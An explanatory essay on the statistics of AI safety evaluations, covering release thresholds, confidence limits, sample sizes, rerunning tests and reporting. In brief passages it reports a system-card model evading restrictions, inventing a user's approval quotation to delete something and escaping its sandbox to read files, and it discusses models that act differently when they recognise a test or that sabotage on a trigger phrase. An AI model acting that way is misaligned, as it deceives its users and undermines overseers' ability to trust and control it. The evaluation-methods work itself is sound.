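Suppose a developer plans to release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of the rollouts from a given seed configuration. The judge flags 12 of 300 rollouts, and people confirm the flags. The observed rate of 4% is under the limit, but a model with a true rate of 6% would misbehave in 12 or fewer of 300 rollouts about 9% of the time. Whether to release the model depends on that risk and on how bad it would be to release a model that exceeds the limit or to hold back one that meets it.

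### A rule based on the cost of each mistake

The developer could release a model whose true rate is above the limit, or block one whose true rate is below it. Let *q* be the probability, given the results, that the true rate is above the limit. Then:

expected cost of releasing = *q* × cost of releasing an unsafe model

expected cost of blocking = (1 − *q*) × cost of blocking a safe model

Releasing has the lower expected cost when:

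*q* < cost of blocking a safe model/(cost of blocking a safe model + cost of releasing an unsafe one)

If releasing an unsafe model would be 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, *q* has to be below 5%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, *q* has to be below 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, any *q* below one half is enough. A developer who only compares the observed rate with the limit is roughly assuming that they are equally bad, because a model exactly at the limit would pass about half the time.

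To keep the risk at 5%, the developer can calculate a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit and release the model only if that limit is below the threshold. For 12 failures in 300 rollouts, the upper limit is 6.4%, so the model does not pass. Under this rule, a model whose true rate is at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 5% is the rule's maximum error rate for such models, which can differ from *q* for a particular model. The two are close if the developer had little reason beforehand to expect either result. If most earlier models from the same training process had failed, *q* would be higher, and the developer should ask for stronger evidence.

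At a 5% threshold, the rule allows up to 8 failures in 300 independent rollouts and up to 38 in 1,000. The table shows how often models with different true failure rates would pass.

| True rate | 300 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 85% | over 99% |
| 3% | 45% | 94% |
| 4% | 15% | 41% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% |

The two tests protect equally well against unsafe models, but the smaller one has a more than 50% chance of blocking a model whose true rate is 3%. A developer who finds the rule too strict can therefore run more rollouts instead of relaxing the rule.

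The right threshold depends on how people will use the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft government guidance on benchmarks, says that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. It also warns that averages treat all failures alike, although deleting a company's database is far worse than returning a result in the wrong format. A developer may need to set a much lower maximum rate for severe failures than for minor ones.

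If a model has to pass a separate test for each of several behaviours, the developer does not need a stricter confidence level for each test. A model that is unsafe on one behaviour still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. But adding tests makes a safe model more likely to fail at least one. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

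### When no failure appears

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 300 rollouts, the limit is about 1%. This is well below a 5% threshold, so a developer using that threshold could release this model. A developer with a 0.1% threshold would need about 3,000 clean rollouts.

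Now suppose the 300 rollouts come from 30 scenarios with ten rollouts each, and results for the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. With the same record of no failures, the upper limit is now 3/55, or roughly 5.5%, which is above a 5% threshold.

This figure is approximate because the effective-sample formula was designed for variances, not for the chance of seeing no failures. An exact calculation gives a limit of 3.4% if the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. The limit is 5.0% in the worst case, where a few scenarios each make the target fail about half the time and the others never do. If no rollout fails, the developer cannot tell which case applies or even estimate the correlation, because every rollout has the same value. The correlation has to come from a pilot or from another target that sometimes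 failed.

The limit also covers only failures the judge can detect. If the judge catches 90% of failures and flags none in 300 independent rollouts, the limit is 1.1%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, clean results give no information about how often that kind occurs. And if all 300 scenarios came from one run of the generator, they share a suite effect, so another suite might provoke failures that this one did not.

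### Telling two models apart

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of independent items for each model is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true failure rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

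| True rates | Items needed per model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

Safer models are harder to compare because their failure rates are low and the differences between them are small. Halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% is much easier to detect than halving it from 1% to 0.5%.

Bloom's benchmark used 300 rollouts for each behaviour. If two models have true rates of 5% and 3%, a comparison with 300 independent rollouts per model has only about a 24% chance of detecting the difference. The observed difference would have to be at least 3.1 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true 2-point difference by half or more.

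If both models are tested on the same items and their results correlate at 0.3, the required number drops from 1,500 to about 1,070. If each model gets its own suites of 100 items and results within a suite correlate at 0.02, as in the earlier invented example, the number rises to about 4,500.

Adding test items cannot help if the result depends on a setting that the evaluator has averaged over. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared small language models on four benchmarks, asking the questions both alone and after two solved examples. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B without examples and 16.6 points above it with them. Averaging the two settings put Qwen 6.4 points ahead and hid the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, and 15 of them had a single winner after averaging.

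One recommendation is to decide before the analysis which parts of a test are *replicates*, such as equivalent wordings of the instructions, and which are *protocols*, such as the number of examples. The evaluator then averages over replicates but reports each protocol separately, and names a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead under every protocol. Otherwise, naming no winner is a legitimate result. For generated safety tests, the choice of generator should probably count as a protocol, because different generators can produce such different tests.

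The intervals also have to allow for the number of comparisons. If an evaluator compares two equally safe models on 40 kinds of behaviour at the 5% level, about two differences will be significant by chance. Li and Ni use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to make even one false claim on a benchmark unlikely. When they compared models with themselves, using different halves of the prompt settings, their method produced a false winner 3.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the averaged comparison.

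### Running the test again after a failure

Suppose a developer releases a model if its observed failure rate in 300 rollouts is below 5%. A model with a true rate of 6% fails this test most of the time, but passes about one run in five. If the developer reruns it with new suites until it passes, up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

A reader who sees only the passing run cannot know that four others failed. If the developer instead pooled the five runs and applied the same rule to all 1,500 rollouts, the model would pass only about 4% of the time.

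Using the upper confidence limit does not solve this problem. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing one run, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer who allows five separate attempts can use a 99% limit for each, which brings the chance of passing at least once back to about 5%. Pooling the runs is usually better because it uses all the evidence.

A developer may have good reason to rerun a test, for example if the software crashed or the generator wrote scenarios that made no sense. But a developer looks harder for such faults after a bad result than after a good one. The plan should therefore state in advance what counts as an invalid run, how many runs there will be and how the developer will combine their results. The report should include every run.

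If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the new version is a different model and needs its own test. That test needs new scenarios, because the retraining may have fixed the model's behavior only in the scenarios it failed. The report should still include the earlier versions, because testing 20 slightly different versions and releasing the first one that passes is the same mistake as rerunning the test 20 times.

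### Failures too rare to see

If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a suite of 300 rollouts has a 3% chance of containing a failure. It would take about 30,000 independent rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. But if users had ten million similar conversations in a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, describes failures in this range. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model, it found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, the model exploited a weakness to read files outside its isolated environment. Anthropic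 acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test conversations to characterise well.

Researchers can try to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query with a one-in-a-million probability will almost never produce the behaviour in a test, but it is still informative if researchers can estimate that probability. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. They used this pattern to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

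The best-of-*N* methods described earlier predict what happens when someone repeats the same request more often, while this method predicts what happens when the model receives more requests. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, then for *n* independent queries:

chance that at least one exceeds τ = 1 − *F*(τ)^*n*

If one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, the chance of drawing at least one such query is about 10% in 100 queries, 63% in 1,000 and nearly 100% in 10,000.

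The formula is simple, but *F* is hard to estimate near the top, where the dangerous queries are. A test with 1,000 queries contains almost no direct evidence about the worst query in a million. To estimate *F* that far beyond the data, researchers have to assume that the curve continues in a regular way. The branch of statistics that studies this kind of extrapolation is called extreme value theory.

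*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used the same approach on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). Estimates from 30% of the queries predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. This is encouraging, but the larger group was only about 2.3 times as large as the smaller one. If paraphrases of the same original were in both groups, the test was also easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

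Forecasts of this kind cannot predict a failure whose cause the test never triggers. A model trained to sabotage work only when a query contains a certain phrase might have an ordinary-looking curve on all other queries. The forecasts also apply only to more queries from the same source, so a test written by a generator forecasts results on, say, a million more queries from that generator. A forecast for real use needs queries that resemble those of real users, and the developer still has to monitor the model after release to check the forecast.

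### One number for several kinds of safety

A deployment decision would be simpler if a developer could combine many tests into one safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined how reliable such a score would be. It tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The models answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, the software that wraps a model to make it work as an agent. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer, and the third, called map-reduce, split each task into smaller questions. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored responses.

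Gringras then asked whether a model's average over all these tests would keep its position if someone chose other scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient *G* measures this. In this design, it is:

*G* = V(model)/[V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(remainder)/16]

The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. A value of 0 would mean the average is no use for predicting how models compare on other tests, while 0.879 would mean it predicts this well. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models, after Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results.

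The estimate also depends on choices that reasonable researchers might make differently. *G* was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include all six models, and 0.00 with the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that a composite score is "not a defensible basis" for deciding whether to deploy a model, but accepts that the data do not show the score's reliability to be zero.

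The largest problem was that models ranked differently on different benchmarks. Adding tests would help, but Gringras projects a *G* of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, which would still be low for a decision about one model. *G* is the coefficient for ranking models, and the coefficient for judging a model against a fixed threshold would be no higher.

If these four benchmarks are the only ones that matter for a developer's product, the developer can treat them as fixed. This removes the main source of error, and the published variance components then imply a reliability of about 0.9. The score would be fairly stable across scaffolds, but it would describe only those four benchmarks, so it would not support a claim that the model is safe in general.

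A stable average can hide large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. A company deploying Opus 4.6 with map-reduce could not detect that model's decline from the average.

Gringras proposes publishing a grid instead, with a separate safety rate for each benchmark and scaffold. Each scaffold would also have a "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the increase in the failure rate. For map-reduce, the failure rate rose by 7.3 percentage points across the four benchmarks, or about one extra failure in every 14 questions. This is easier to picture than a percentage, but it applies to the benchmark questions, and ordinary users may ask very different ones.

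### What a system card reports

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports about 4,100 sessions from a mostly handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. An investigator model conducts each session, and a separate judge scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions. An earlier version of the audit, summarised in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, had 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios.

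Both versions have about two sessions for each scenario, so Anthropic used the extra effort to add scenarios instead of repeats. This is usually the better choice for an overall score. If the scores of two sessions from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 4,100 sessions would give an overall score about as precise as 2,700 independent sessions would. The precision would be lower if scores also cluster by kind of misbehaviour, as they did in the audits by Chen and colleagues.

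The number of sessions that test a particular behaviour can be much smaller than the total. Suppose only one scenario in 20 gives the model a real chance to conceal a mistake. Then about 205 of the 4,100 sessions test for concealment, equivalent to about 140 independent ones. If the model concealed nothing in any of them, the average over all sessions would be zero, but the upper limit for the rate of concealment in such situations would be about 2%. Anthropic says that these scores, like Petri's, are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

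The card uses the audit to compare models, describing Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour and an improvement on Mythos 5. Anthropic also used other evidence in its overall risk judgment, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" partly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The audit is therefore not a pass/fail test. But a claim of a slight regression still needs an interval for the difference, because chance can more easily explain a small difference than a large one.

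The card also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. In it, Claude mentions an audit result that Anthropic had left out, and Anthropic replies that the result was within noise. That is a fair reason not to highlight the result, but publishing it in a full table would still be useful, because a small difference that recurs in the same direction over several releases could become convincing.

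The commentator cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, says the later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity to find out whether it treated the audit as a test. cheema notes that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

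The effect could be large. If a model recognised a test in 43% of transcripts and never misbehaved in those, but misbehaved in 2% of the rest, its overall rate would be 1.1%, little more than half its rate when unaware. If recognising a test made the model misbehave more, the overall rate would be too high. Comparing aware and unaware transcripts from the same scenarios would be a first step towards measuring the effect, but scenarios that are easier to recognise as tests may also differ in other ways.

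### A reporting list

A score that supports a deployment decision should come with the following information.

- The threshold, the confidence level and the planned number of runs, all fixed before testing. A developer who chooses them afterwards can make almost any result pass. For comparisons, the plan should include the smallest difference that matters, which Gringras set at 2 points.
- What the score is supposed to estimate. A rate for these particular items, which NIST would call benchmark accuracy, has a narrower interval than a rate for everything the generator might write.
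- The number of suites, base scenarios, items and rollouts, and how many versions of each conversation the generator tried. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether 300 rollouts are worth 300 observations or 55.
- The seed configuration, the items, and the exact versions and settings of the target, generator and judge. Changing only the generator moved one reward-hacking score from 1.7 to 4.8. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because a different Gemini model from the intended one had produced them.
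- The format of the questions and the software around the target. Gringras found gaps of about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, although the two versions also had different scoring methods.
- Every run, including failed and excluded ones, with the reason for each exclusion. Exclusions alone moved Gringras's coefficient from 0.00 to 0.251.
- An interval, the method behind it, and the sources of variation it includes. An interval that covers only repeated rollouts can be several times too narrow for a claim about new suites.
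- Results for each scenario, with more than one run for at least some of them. Researchers at Princeton University, who run each task five times, explain that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably, even if the two have the same average.
- The judge's error rates on human-labelled transcripts from the same suite, for each target. A judge that was accurate on last year's scenarios may miss the failures in new ones.
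- Results for a model known to have the behaviour and one known not to. A rate of zero is reassuring only if the same test finds the behaviour where it exists.
- How often the target recognised the test, and how its behaviour differed when it did.
- The worst failures as well as the average. One transcript in which a model deletes a company's backups may matter more than a hundred in which it flatters the user.
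- The transcripts, or access to them for outside reviewers when publication would be dangerous. Reading them can expose mistakes that no interval would show.

One of Gringras's own bugs shows why the last item matters. A program that extracted multiple-choice answers sometimes read the word "I", as in "I can determine that", as the letter of an answer. With this bug, two agent frameworks scored 48 points apart on a test of factual recall. After Gringras fixed it, the gap was 15 points. Statistical checks with different analysis choices had missed the bug, and Gringras found it by comparing raw answers with their scores.

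Most of the list takes little work to report, because evaluators already have the counts, settings and failed runs in their records. Human labels and additional test suites take more. If the budget is limited, evaluators should use the threshold to decide how to spend it. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 5%, a developer does not need a precise interval to reject a model that fails 40% of the time, but approving one that fails 3% of the time requires both a large sample and an accurate judge.

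Outside reviewers who don't test a model themselves can check a conclusion only as far as the published details allow. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability without testing the models.

### Scores meant for discovery or tracking

Evaluators may object that most generated audits are meant to find unexpected behaviour or check whether models are improving, not to support a decision on their own. Requiring 1,500 independent items for every question would make exploratory work impossible. This is a good reason not to apply the whole list to every audit, because the evidence needed depends on how the results will be used.

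If the claim is only that a behaviour can happen, one confirmed transcript can be enough, and the evaluator doesn't need to report an uncertainty interval. The evaluator should publish the transcript, the instructions that led to it, the models involved and the number of attempts, and a person should check that the behaviour is real. Such a finding can justify delaying a release if the behaviour is severe. But an exploratory audit that finds nothing can't justify approving a release unless the evaluator also shows how likely the audit was to find the problem if it existed.

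Tracking changes between models requires more, but it doesn't require an accurate absolute rate. The evaluator should test the old and new models with the same scenarios, generator, judge and settings, and publish the difference in their scores with an uncertainty interval. A saved reference model and some fixed test items help to show whether a score changed because the target model changed or because the test did. The judge can be somewhat too harsh as long as it is equally harsh to both models. The evaluator can check this by having people label a small sample of each model's responses.

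A developer may describe an audit as exploratory, then publish its average in a chart, and later cite the chart as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, all without running a new test. The audit then has to meet the standard for a deployment decision, and the developer may have to rerun it with a threshold and a plan fixed beforehand.
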